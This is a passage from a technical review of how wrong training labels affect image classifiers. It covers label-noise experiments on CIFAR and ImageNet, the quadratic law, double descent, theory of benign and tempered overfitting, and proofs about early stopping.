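| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 81.6% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 78.7% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | 40% | 78.7% | 61.2% | 74.8% |

Removing the images that the filter flagged as mislabelled recovered 63 to 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. The harm from training on wrong labels probably accounts for an even larger share of the loss, because the filter made mistakes. On CIFAR it missed 12 to 16 per cent of the corrupted labels, and 8 to 12 per cent of the images it removed had uncorrupted labels. When every label was correct, the method hardly changed accuracy, so its benefit on the corrupted data must come mainly from removing wrong labels.

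In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on noisy datasets until the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. They then used each example's gradient to flag likely errors, removed these and trained again. Test accuracy rose in all 22 combinations of network and noisy dataset, by 11.5 points on average and by 28 to 47 points with 60 per cent symmetric noise. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random, which changed accuracy by only −1.7 to +1.8 points.

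Losing the images therefore had little effect on these networks' accuracy, and nearly all the recoverable loss in accuracy came from the wrong labels. However, pretrained networks need fewer examples to learn a new task, so missing labels probably reduce accuracy more when a network is trained from scratch.

Wrong labels can do enough harm to outweigh a large advantage in data. On Clothing1M, where about 38 per cent of the labels are wrong, Song, Hu and colleagues report 68.9 per cent accuracy after ordinary training on the million noisy examples and 75.2 per cent after training on 50,000 clean ones. The noisy examples were still useful, since a network trained first on them, with suspected errors removed, and then on the clean set reached 80.3 per cent.

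### Accuracy at different noise rates

Zhang and colleagues' test-error curve for CIFAR-10 climbs steadily to 90 per cent as more training labels are redrawn, but it shows only each network's final error. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, report both the highest test accuracy at any epoch ("best") and the average over the last ten epochs ("last"). They trained an 18-layer residual network with cross-entropy and weight decay for 300 epochs. Their noise levels are shares of labels redrawn, so the table adds the expected share of labels that were wrong.

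| Dataset | Labels redrawn | Labels wrong | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 45% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 72% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 81% | 42.7% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 19.8% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.5% | 46.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 79.2% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 89.1% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

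The gap between test accuracy at the best epoch and at the last ranged from 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent of labels redrawn to 36.8 points on CIFAR-10 with 80 per cent redrawn. The best accuracies are slightly too high because the best epoch was chosen using the test set. Systematic errors widened the gap. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 72.3 per cent with the usual class-dependent noise, which makes 20 per cent of all labels wrong, but by only 4.1 points with 18 per cent of labels wrong at random.

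These figures are historical baselines, and a current network and training recipe would give different ones. Researchers still use the same two measures, and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) defines them in the same way. Recent experiments with other set-ups, including the 2026 cross-entropy experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, also show large losses of test accuracy.

### The quadratic law

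The last accuracies on CIFAR-10 are close to the shares of training labels that were correct, which were 82, 55, 28 and 19 per cent. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) explain this by assuming that a network's predictions on new images have the same distribution as the noisy training labels. Under this assumption, if annotators label 5 per cent of deer as "horse", the network will also label 5 per cent of new deer as "horse".

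With symmetric noise at rate ε and c classes, the network then predicts the true class of a new image with probability 1 − ε and each wrong class with probability ε/(c − 1). Clean test accuracy is therefore 1 − ε.

The result is different if the test labels contain the same noise. For any true class, the prediction and the test label are then independent draws from one distribution. They can agree in two ways:

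- Both are the true class, with probability (1 − ε)².
- Both are the same wrong class. This has probability (ε/(c − 1))² for each of the c − 1 wrong classes, or ε²/(c − 1) in total.

The expected accuracy on noisy test labels is the sum,

(1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1).

For ten classes and a noise rate of 20 per cent, the network's expected accuracy on noisy test labels is 0.8² + 0.2²/9 ≈ 0.644, or 64.4 per cent. It would score 80 per cent on clean test labels. A network that always predicted the true class would score 80 per cent on the noisy labels and 100 per cent on the clean ones.

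Chen and colleagues say that their formula perfectly fits the curve published by Zhang and colleagues. If so, the test labels behind that curve were noisy too. With half the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, the formula predicts 32.5 per cent accuracy, whereas the assumption behind it predicts 55 per cent on clean test labels. Both predictions fall to 10 per cent when every label is random, so accuracy at that point cannot show whether the test labels were noisy.

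Chen and colleagues tested the law by corrupting the labels of CIFAR-10, splitting the dataset in half, and training a 110-layer residual network on one half. The network's accuracy on the noisy labels of the other half followed the law. Some results were slightly lower than predicted, as expected from a network that also makes ordinary mistakes. At a noise rate of 70 per cent, the mix of predictions for each true class closely matched the mix of training labels for that class.

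The law also predicts how well a network can pick out correct labels in data it has not trained on. At 20 per cent noise, a held-out label that matches the network's prediction should be correct with probability 0.64/0.644, or 99.3 per cent. At 50 per cent noise, the probability falls to 90 per cent. The measured values were close to these predictions.

However, the algebra proves the law only if the assumption holds. Chen and colleagues base the assumption on independent examples and a high-capacity network, but these conditions do not guarantee it. A large network could memorise the wrong label of each mislabelled training image and still predict the true class of every other image. The law also does not seem to require complete memorisation. Chen and colleagues trained with data augmentation, and their network reached only 58 per cent training accuracy at 70 per cent noise.

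### Predictions that copy the noise

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) generalise this idea in *Distributional Generalization*. They propose that a classifier's outputs have roughly the same distribution on new data as on the training data, even when many individual predictions are wrong.

In one experiment, researchers sorted the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects and labelled 30 per cent of the cats as objects, which made 3 per cent of all the training labels wrong. A wide residual network that fitted every label then classified roughly 30 per cent of the test cats as objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. The network reproduced the error at about the same rate in cats even though its training labels never distinguished cats from other animals.

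They also relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class as another, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. An ideal classifier would ignore these errors up to a probability of one half and then switch completely to the wrong class. The trained network instead made the error on new images about as often as it occurred in the training labels. This was also true when each class kept half its labels and lost 20 per cent to one other class and 30 per cent to another.

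For a classifier f that fits all its training labels, their main conjecture is

(L(x), f(x)) has nearly the same distribution as (L(x), y),

where x is a new image, y is a label drawn with the same noise as the training labels, and L sorts images into groups. The groups must be ones that the same kind of network could learn to recognise accurately from the same number of examples. If L is the true class, the conjecture becomes the assumption made by Chen and colleagues.

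The conditions on L and f explain two failures. A fully connected network did not confine the errors to cats, because such networks cannot reliably distinguish cats from dogs. A residual network stopped early did not reproduce the errors, because it had not fitted them in the training set.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. With symmetric noise, that label is wrong with probability ε, so if the two images share a true class, the prediction is also wrong with probability ε. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that neural networks are local in a similar way. The same behaviour appears in decision trees and kernel methods, so it can occur without cross-entropy.

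### Where networks do better than copying

The copying rule leaves out the mistakes a network makes even when trained on clean labels, so it should overestimate accuracy on hard tasks. On CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent of labels redrawn, 80.2 per cent of the labels were correct, but final test accuracy was 61.8 per cent. Residual networks often reach about 77 per cent on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Multiplying that figure by the share of correct labels gives 62 per cent, close to the observed value. With half the labels redrawn, the product is 39 per cent and the observed accuracy was 37.3 per cent. With 80 per cent redrawn, the product is 16 per cent but the network reached only 8.8 per cent, presumably because it no longer distinguished the classes as well.

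Other networks had a higher test accuracy than the rule gives when it multiplies clean accuracy by the share of correct labels. The wide residual network that Song, Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 84.4 per cent with only 64 per cent of its labels correct. Their ImageNet network reached 61.2 per cent with 40 per cent of labels redrawn, where the rule gives about 47. These networks may not have fitted all the wrong labels. But in the MNIST experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, a network that had memorised 98 per cent of its wrong labels also did somewhat better than the rule, reaching 65.9 per cent at a noise rate of 40 per cent.

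One possible reason is that a network combines the labels of several similar images. Suppose it predicted by a vote among three training images of the same true class, with ties broken at random. At a symmetric noise rate of 36 per cent with ten classes, the vote would be right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a single label. If all the wrong labels were the same class, the vote would be right only 70 per cent of the time. This could help explain why class-dependent errors did more damage in the results of Li, Socher and Hoi.

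### Many random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these losses. They added randomly labelled examples to a correctly labelled training set. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 91 per cent accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network reached 85 per cent with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, an 18-layer network's top five guesses included the correct class 70 per cent of the time.

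Most experiments replace correct labels with wrong ones, while Rolnick and colleagues left the number of clean labels unchanged. The table compares their CIFAR-10 experiment with the noisiest one by Li, Socher and Hoi. The counts for deer are expected values and include random labels that happen to be correct.

| | Labels replaced (90% redrawn) | Labels added (10 random per clean) |
|---|---|---|
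| Training examples | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Share of labels wrong | 81% | 82% |
| Deer labelled "deer" | 950 | 10,000 |
| Deer given each other label | 450 | 5,000 |
| Test accuracy | 42.7% best, 16.8% last | 85% |

In both cases the correct label is about twice as common as any other, but the second dataset has more than ten times as many correctly labelled examples. The networks also differ, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

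In this design, the network still needs more clean labels as noise increases. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues attribute the robustness to gradients from random labels cancelling out, which also favours correct labels early in ordinary training. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches gave higher accuracy under heavy noise.

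Rolnick and colleagues' design also limits memorisation. They reused the same images, so each CIFAR-10 picture appeared once with its correct label and about ten times with random ones. No network can fit all of these contradictory labels. The best fit for a picture of a deer gives "deer" a probability of about 18 per cent and every other class about 9 per cent, so the network still classifies the picture correctly. To check whether the reuse mattered, they trained on 2,500 clean MNIST labels plus random labels on either the same images or new ones. The accuracies were nearly identical, but MNIST is an easy dataset, so this does not show that memorisation would be harmless on photographs.

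How much the added examples reduced accuracy depended on which images carried the random labels. When the images came from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about half as much, and when they were pure noise, it did not fall. Networks can fit random labels on noise images, but any pockets that form around them lie far from the photographs in the test set.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) found a similar trade-off with new images, replacing part of CIFAR-10 with noisily labelled pictures from a large web collection. When ten noisy pictures replaced each clean one, a ResNet-18's test accuracy rose despite the higher noise rate, because the number of correct labels grew fast enough. Rolnick and colleagues always found clean labels better than noisy ones for a fixed number of examples.

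### Errors made by people

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N allow a direct comparison between human and artificial label errors, because crowd workers relabelled images whose true classes were already known. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The "aggregate" version uses the majority vote, and the "random" versions each use one worker's label. The "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, so its 40 per cent noise rate is higher than a typical worker's. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image.

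*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* trained a ResNet-34 with cross-entropy on these labels. For comparison, it trained on artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but with the errors on randomly chosen images of each class.

| Training labels | Wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | about 0% | 92.9% | – |
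| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | about 0% | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors lowered test accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points more than artificial errors with the same class confusions. On CIFAR-100, the difference was about one point. At the highest noise rate, networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels scored well above what the copying rule predicts, so they had probably not memorised every error, or the figures come from a favourable epoch.

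*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also measured memorisation, counting an image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95 per cent. Mislabelled images reached this threshold faster when people had made the errors. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, whose wrong labels are easier to fit.

Human errors are also partly systematic. If workers often label boxy cars as trucks, for example, a network can learn that tendency and apply it to new cars. This would explain why human errors reduce test accuracy more than randomly placed ones. It is also compatible with the lower adversarial risk that Paleka and Sanyal found for human errors.

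Some of the human "errors" are debatable. Several CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to label these "man", while the official label is "flatfish". Others are mistakes, and for pine trees, shrews and streetcars the most common label was wrong. Collecting more labels in the same way would not solve this, because Rolnick and colleagues' networks tolerated heavy noise only while the correct label was the most common.

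## Model size, double descent and benign overfitting

The accuracy a network loses to wrong labels also depends on its size. Very small networks cannot fit the wrong labels, and widening them lowers test error. Somewhat larger networks fit some of the wrong labels, and their test error rises with width. Test error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit the whole training set. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, although the network still fits every wrong label. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

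Wilson points out that double descent is older than modern deep learning, with examples going back to 1989. It also occurs in random forests and in linear models with random features.

### Networks of different widths

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained families of image networks, varying only the width within each family. They used cross-entropy without weight decay or dropout, and trained each ResNet-18 for 4,000 epochs. Every label they changed went to a different class, so their noise levels are the actual fractions of wrong labels. The table shows whether test error peaked as width increased.

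| Data and network | No added noise | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plateau | Peak | Peak |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer convolutional | No peak | Peak | Peak |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Peak | Peak | Peak |

Label noise made the peak in test error higher and moved it to wider networks, because fitting labels that follow no pattern takes more capacity. Data augmentation and larger training sets also moved it to wider networks. Rademacher complexity cannot be used to predict where the peak will be, because it does not depend on how noisy the training labels are.

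Nakkiran and colleagues propose a measure called effective model complexity, which depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the architecture. It is the largest number of examples on which a procedure reaches a training error close to zero, which in practice they take to mean up to about 10 per cent. They conjecture that raising this number lowers test error when it is well above or well below the size of the training set, but may raise or lower test error when the two are about equal. They cannot yet say how wide this critical range is.

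More data can therefore fail to help. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of labels wrong, larger training sets lowered the test error of small and large convolutional networks but not of those near the threshold. Longer training also raises a network's effective complexity, so test error can rise and fall during training as well as with width.

The peak also appears on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, so wrong labels are not its only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as one way of making a task too complex for the network. They argue that correct labels would produce the same peak if the rule that assigns them to images were too complicated for the network to learn.

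### Why the threshold is the worst place

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a network at the threshold can fit the training set with effectively only one function. Making that function fit even a few wrong labels disrupts its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit the training set with many different functions, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels with less effect on other images. This explanation is an intuition for deep networks, but the same effect can be derived exactly for linear regression.

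Suppose a linear model has p features, each an independent standard normal variable, and trains on n examples whose numerical targets contain random errors with variance σ². The model minimises squared error and, if several weight vectors fit perfectly, uses the shortest. On new inputs, the errors in the targets add an average squared error of

σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and

σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1.

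With 100 training examples, this gives:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, in units of σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Near 100 features, the model needs very large weights to fit the errors, and these weights distort its predictions for new inputs. With 1,000 features, it can fit the same errors with small changes to many weights. However, the table doesn't include errors in learning the pattern itself. If all 1,000 features matter equally, 100 examples determine only a tenth of the directions in the weight space, and the model misses most of the pattern. Extra features make noise harmless overall only if the pattern is strong enough in the directions the model learns.

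### Wrong labels raise the variance

Statisticians divide average squared error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, is from the correct answer. Variance is how much the prediction differs between training sets. Textbooks traditionally taught that larger models have lower bias and higher variance.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured both. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into halves of 25,000 images, trained a ResNet-34 on each and compared the two networks' output probabilities on test images. They did this for three random splits at each width, using squared loss. For two networks with outputs f_1 and f_2, the estimated variance on an image is

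½ × the squared distance between f_1 and f_2.

If one network assigns a picture of a deer probabilities of 90 per cent for "deer" and 10 per cent for "cat", and the other assigns 50 per cent to each, the variance is ½(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.16. The average squared error of the two networks is 0.26, so the squared bias is 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10.

Yang and colleagues found that bias fell steadily as networks became wider, while variance rose and then fell, contrary to the textbook account in which it keeps rising. In most of their experiments bias was much larger than variance, so total error fell with width. Variance increased when they redrew some of the training labels at random. With enough of this noise, the initial rise in variance outweighed the fall in bias and produced double descent in total error.

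They also tested cross-entropy, using an equivalent way of dividing the loss into bias and variance. With 10,000 training images and no added noise, variance again rose and then fell, and so did the total loss. The cross-entropy estimates are less reliable because they overstate bias and understate variance, but the curves kept the same shapes with more splits.

A two-layer linear network with a random first layer shows how variance can have a peak when total error does not. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions. With correct labels, abundant data and very weak regularisation, Yang and colleagues proved results that simplify, for γ up to 1, to

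squared bias = (1 − γ)², variance = γ(1 − γ), total error = 1 − γ.

Variance peaks at γ = 0.5, where it makes up half the error, but the total error falls steadily. The researchers suspect that regularisation causes variance to fall in wide deep networks, but they have not proved it.

### Whether large networks isolate wrong labels

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) proposes a more specific explanation for the second fall in test error. It suggests that a wide network places each mislabelled image among correctly labelled images of its true class. A new picture of a deer that resembles a deer labelled "cat" would then also be near many correctly labelled deer, so the network would classify it correctly.

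They tested this on the last hidden layer of networks trained with cross-entropy. They redrew 10 or 20 per cent of the training labels, which made about 9 or 18 per cent wrong. For each image with a redrawn label, they found the most similar images among those with unaltered labels and checked whether most of these belonged to the image's original class. The table gives the approximate share of images that passed this check.

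| Network and data | Near the threshold | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4,000 MNIST images | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Below 60% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two networks, the share rose as test error fell, which supports the explanation. ResNet-18 contradicts it, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Beyond the threshold, the neighbours of its mislabelled images belonged to the class of the wrong label, yet its test error still fell with width. The second fall in test error therefore does not require mislabelled images to be isolated in the last hidden layer.

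The MNIST result may also have a simpler cause. Umar and colleagues found that, with the same amount of MNIST data, the features of very wide networks became almost interchangeable with random ones. Images of the same digit usually have similar raw pixels, so a hidden layer that training had barely changed might also pass the check. If so, the wide network would have kept the mislabelled images near their true classes without learning to do so.

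Somepalli and colleagues' distance measurements showed that the isolated region around a mislabelled image need not be tiny. Gu and colleagues cite similar work by Gamba and colleagues, in which large networks confidently predicted the wrong labels over large volumes around the mislabelled images.

The second fall in test error may not continue indefinitely. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (Gu, 2024) cites Xue and colleagues (2022), who argue that test error goes through a "final ascent" when label noise is high.

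### What makes overfitting benign

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, call overfitting benign when the classifier fits every training label with high probability and its test error approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. This is stricter than requiring test error to fall as the network grows, because a large network can do better than a medium-sized one and still lose a lot of accuracy.

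Their theorem is for two classes, +1 and −1, which are equally common. An example of class y is a vector with p dimensions,

x = yμ + z,

where μ is a fixed signal and z is random noise in the input. Each of the n training labels is then flipped with probability η, which is below one half. Theorems of this kind usually describe the signal by its length, here m.

The classifier is linear and trains on the two-class version of cross-entropy by gradient descent. If a linear boundary can separate the labels, training turns the classifier towards the boundary with the largest margin, as Soudry and colleagues proved. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse that final boundary. When the entries of z are independent with variance 1, and under further conditions on p and m, the test error on equally noisy labels is at most

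η + C/(1 − 2η)² × (ηn/p + 1/m² + p/(nm⁴)),

where C is a constant. For Gaussian noise and p much larger than n², overfitting is benign if m is much larger than (p/n)^(1/4). If m only keeps pace with (p/n)^(1/4) or falls behind it, overfitting is not benign.

Take 100 training examples, a million dimensions and a noise rate of 10 per cent. Then p is 100 times n², and (p/n)^(1/4) is 10. The error is easy to calculate if the random parts of the examples are exactly at right angles to one another and to μ, which is nearly true in so many dimensions. The distance D from μ to the boundary then satisfies

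1/D² = 1/m² + (n/p) × [(1 + r)²/(1 − 2η)² − 1 − 2r], with r = p/(nm²),

and the classifier's error on true classes is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D.

| Signal length m | Distance D | Error on true classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 15 | 1.77 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 3.12 | 0.09% |

All four classifiers fit all ten wrong labels. With a signal of 5 the classifier does little better than guessing, and with a signal of 20 it is almost always right.

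Wrong labels can be harmless because each training example has its own random direction, almost at right angles to all the others. The classifier fits a wrong label by adding weight along that example's direction. A new example has hardly any component in that direction, so the added weight barely affects its classification.

Ordinary geometric intuition fails here. The examples of one class lie close to a sphere around μ with a radius of about 1,000. With a signal of 20, the boundary passes only 3.12 units from the sphere's centre and seems to cut it almost in half. But in a million dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies within a few units of any flat plane through its centre, so only 0.09 per cent is on the wrong side. (A change of a few units can also push many examples across the boundary, so benign overfitting does not protect against adversarial examples.)

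### The phase transition

Hashimoto and colleagues also found that the effect of a stronger signal changes when m² is about p/n, or a signal of 100 in the example. Below this point, the last term of the bound is the largest, and a stronger signal reduces it quickly. Well above this point, the largest term is ηn/p, which does not depend on the signal. They proved matching lower bounds in a more restricted setting, so the transition is not just a product of their method.

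If every label is correct, the distance D keeps growing with the signal and reaches 995 when m is 1,000. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, D is 131 at the same m and can never exceed about 133. The boundary has to put the mislabelled examples on the wrong side, which forces the classifier to turn further away from μ as the true classes move further apart. With Gaussian noise, the classifier makes practically no errors at either distance, so the transition matters more for data in which extreme values are common.

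Adding dimensions helps only if they carry enough signal. If p rises to 100 million while the signal m stays at 20, the error rises from 0.09 per cent to about 37 per cent. But if every dimension contributes equally to the signal, m rises to 200, far above the new threshold of about 32, and overfitting remains benign.

Image datasets such as CIFAR-10 are far from meeting these conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. Benign overfitting could still occur, because a deep network does not have to separate the images in pixel space, but the theorem cannot be used to predict it.

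### Results for nonlinear networks

Similar thresholds appear in simple nonlinear networks. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on N examples, each containing one signal vector and one noise vector. They prove that overfitting is benign when N × SNR² is at least of constant order, where SNR is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. Overfitting is harmful when SNR is of the order of 1/√N or smaller. With 10,000 examples, the change therefore comes at an SNR of about 0.01.

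This is weaker evidence about wrong labels than the linear result. In the paper's data model, the signal in an example matches the supplied label even when that label differs from the true class, so a flipped label agrees with its input and the network has no contradiction to memorise. The theorem also requires at least 10^12 dimensions at the change point with 100 examples, where the ratio is 0.1.

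In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) study a small convolutional network whose training labels are all correct, so "overfitting" means memorising noise in the inputs. For classes of equal size with the same noise in every direction, their condition for benign overfitting reduces to nm⁴/p being large, as in the linear model. They also show that memorised details can help the network classify unusual examples if the details vary in ways typical of a class, which agrees with Feldman's account of rare cases.

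### Harm that more data does not remove

The benign results rely on the number of dimensions growing much faster than the number of examples. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved an opposite result for a fixed number of dimensions, d. They considered functions that fit noisy numerical labels exactly and are almost as smooth as possible. They measured smoothness with the Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order k, so smoother functions have smaller norms.

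Suppose a function fits every label and its norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. For a certain range of k, the function's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least

C × γ^(−sd/(ks − d)),

where s is the exponent used to measure the size of the derivatives and C is a constant greater than zero. This limit does not shrink as the training set grows.

The proof has three steps:

1. Build a function that fits all the labels by placing a smooth bump at each training point. Its norm sets an upper limit on the smallest possible norm.
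2. Show that a fixed share of the training points have noisy labels and are reasonably far from their neighbours.
3. Show that a function with a norm this small cannot change quickly enough to confine the error to those points, so it also makes poor predictions around them.

More data shrinks the region each wrong label affects but also creates more such regions. For example, 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a line of length 1, with 10 per cent of labels wrong, include 100 wrong labels. If each spoils predictions over half the gap between neighbouring points, together they affect 100 × 0.0005, or 5 per cent of the line. With a million points, 100,000 wrong labels each affect a stretch a thousandth as long, so the total is still 5 per cent.

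The theorem does not show that the harm is large. C depends on the number of dimensions and the data, and the limit drops quickly for less smooth functions. In three dimensions with k = 2 and s = 2, allowing twice the minimum norm reduces the limit by a factor of 64. The theorem also assumes an exact fit to numerical labels, and it does not show that gradient descent with cross-entropy produces functions smooth enough for the theorem to apply.

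The smoothest functions that fit the data are harmful in this setting, which counts against explaining benign overfitting by a preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related objection that no theorem links the simplicity of the one function that training finds to good predictions.

### Tempered overfitting in image classifiers

A result that rules out benign overfitting can still allow a useful classifier. Mallinar and colleagues (2022), whose classification Karhadkar and colleagues cite, therefore distinguish benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. In the tempered case, the harm from fitting noise stays limited but does not vanish as the training set grows. In the catastrophic case, it overwhelms what the model has learned. The theorem about smooth functions rules out the benign case but does not show which of the other two occurs.

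The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If the classes are well separated, its error stays close to the noise rate no matter how much training data it has.

Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic can depend on the number of dimensions and on how error is measured. Karhadkar and colleagues cite Kornowski and colleagues (2023), who studied two-layer networks trained on data with a single true class and some flipped labels. Overfitting was benign when the number of dimensions exceeded roughly n² log n, and tempered in one dimension. Joshi and colleagues (2023) found that overfitting in two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs was tempered for absolute error and catastrophic for squared error.

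Tempered overfitting best describes the results measured in image classifiers. When Li, Socher and Hoi trained networks on CIFAR-10 with up to 45 per cent of labels wrong, the final test errors were close to the noise rate, as they would be for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes did only somewhat better at a noise rate of 40 per cent. These errors are much too high for the overfitting to be benign, but well below the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

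This conclusion applies to the networks and training sets that researchers have measured. The formal categories describe what happens as the training set grows without limit, which an experiment with 50,000 images cannot settle. A direct test would keep the noise rate fixed, train networks to fit every label in larger and larger training sets, and check whether clean test error levels off above the error of a network trained on correct labels.

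## Whether stopping training early always helps

Research on benign overfitting compares a fully trained classifier with the best possible one. Whether early stopping helps depends instead on how the network at the end of training compares with the same network at an earlier epoch. A network can finish training with a high test error that was no lower at any earlier epoch, in which case stopping early would not have helped.

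After early learning, a network fits wrong labels while it is still learning from correct labels on unusual images. Early stopping prevents this memorisation but also ends the useful learning. The usual view is that memorisation soon does more harm than the remaining learning does good, so the best network is the one stopped before it fits the wrong labels.

Nobody knows the best epoch in advance. Practitioners therefore keep back part of the training data as a validation set and use the network from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. This can work even if the validation labels are noisy. With c classes and symmetric noise at rate τ, a network with clean accuracy A matches the noisy validation labels with probability

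(1 − τ)A + τ(1 − A)/(c − 1).

If 40 per cent of the labels in a ten-class validation set are wrong at random, a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in accuracy on the true labels lowers validation accuracy from 49 to 38 per cent, so the fall is still visible. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a network that learns them scores higher on a validation set that contains the same errors.

### Proofs that favour stopping

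Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that a network stopped early can ignore wrong labels. They assumed that the inputs form K tight clusters, each belonging to a single class. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. Up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The network has one hidden layer and trains with square loss.

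If ρ is at most δ/8 and the hidden layer is wide enough, after at most a constant times K steps the network's output for every training input is closer to the true label than to any other label. The same holds for any new input close enough to a cluster centre. The required width depends on the clusters but not on the number of training examples.

The limit on ρ ensures that a cluster's average label is still closest to the true label. A wrong label differs from the true one by at most 2, so the errors move the average by at most 2ρ, which the limit keeps to at most δ/4. Up to 25 per cent of the labels can be wrong with two classes at −1 and 1, but only about 2.8 per cent with ten evenly spaced classes.

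The network learns these averages first for much the same reason as in Chatterjee's account of aligned gradients. A few directions of weight change shift the outputs for whole clusters at once, while the directions that separate one input from its neighbours change the output much less. Li and colleagues found a similar structure in a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 parameters. For 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the effect of the strongest one.

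They also proved that a network can fit different labels on two nearby inputs only if its weights move far from their starting values, and that the required distance grows as the inputs get closer together. However, neither theorem shows that the fully trained network makes worse predictions. Their evidence for that is experimental. A four-layer network on MNIST lost test accuracy as it fitted randomly reassigned labels.

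Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, did prove that test error is high at the end. They used a two-layer convolutional network, the two-class version of cross-entropy and inputs with two patches, one containing a class signal and the other random noise. For each training example, let γ be how strongly the network has learned the signal and r how strongly it has memorised that example's noise patch. The network's margin in favour of the supplied label is roughly

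γ + r if the label is correct, and r − γ if it is wrong.

At first γ is larger than r, so the network predicts the true class of every training example. If training stops then, the test error is close to zero in high dimensions. As training continues, r exceeds γ for a constant share of the mislabelled examples, and the test error is eventually at least half the flip rate (or half the lower rate, if the two classes have different flip rates).

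The lower bound depends on an unusual test set. Each test input contains a noise patch from a training example, with some new noise added. The reused patch imitates an irrelevant feature, such as a background, that appears in both sets. If the training example was mislabelled, its memorised patch pushes the prediction towards the label it was given in training. That label is incorrect for about half of such test inputs, which is why the bound has a factor of one half. With entirely new noise patches, memorisation would probably do much less harm, as in the linear model of benign overfitting.

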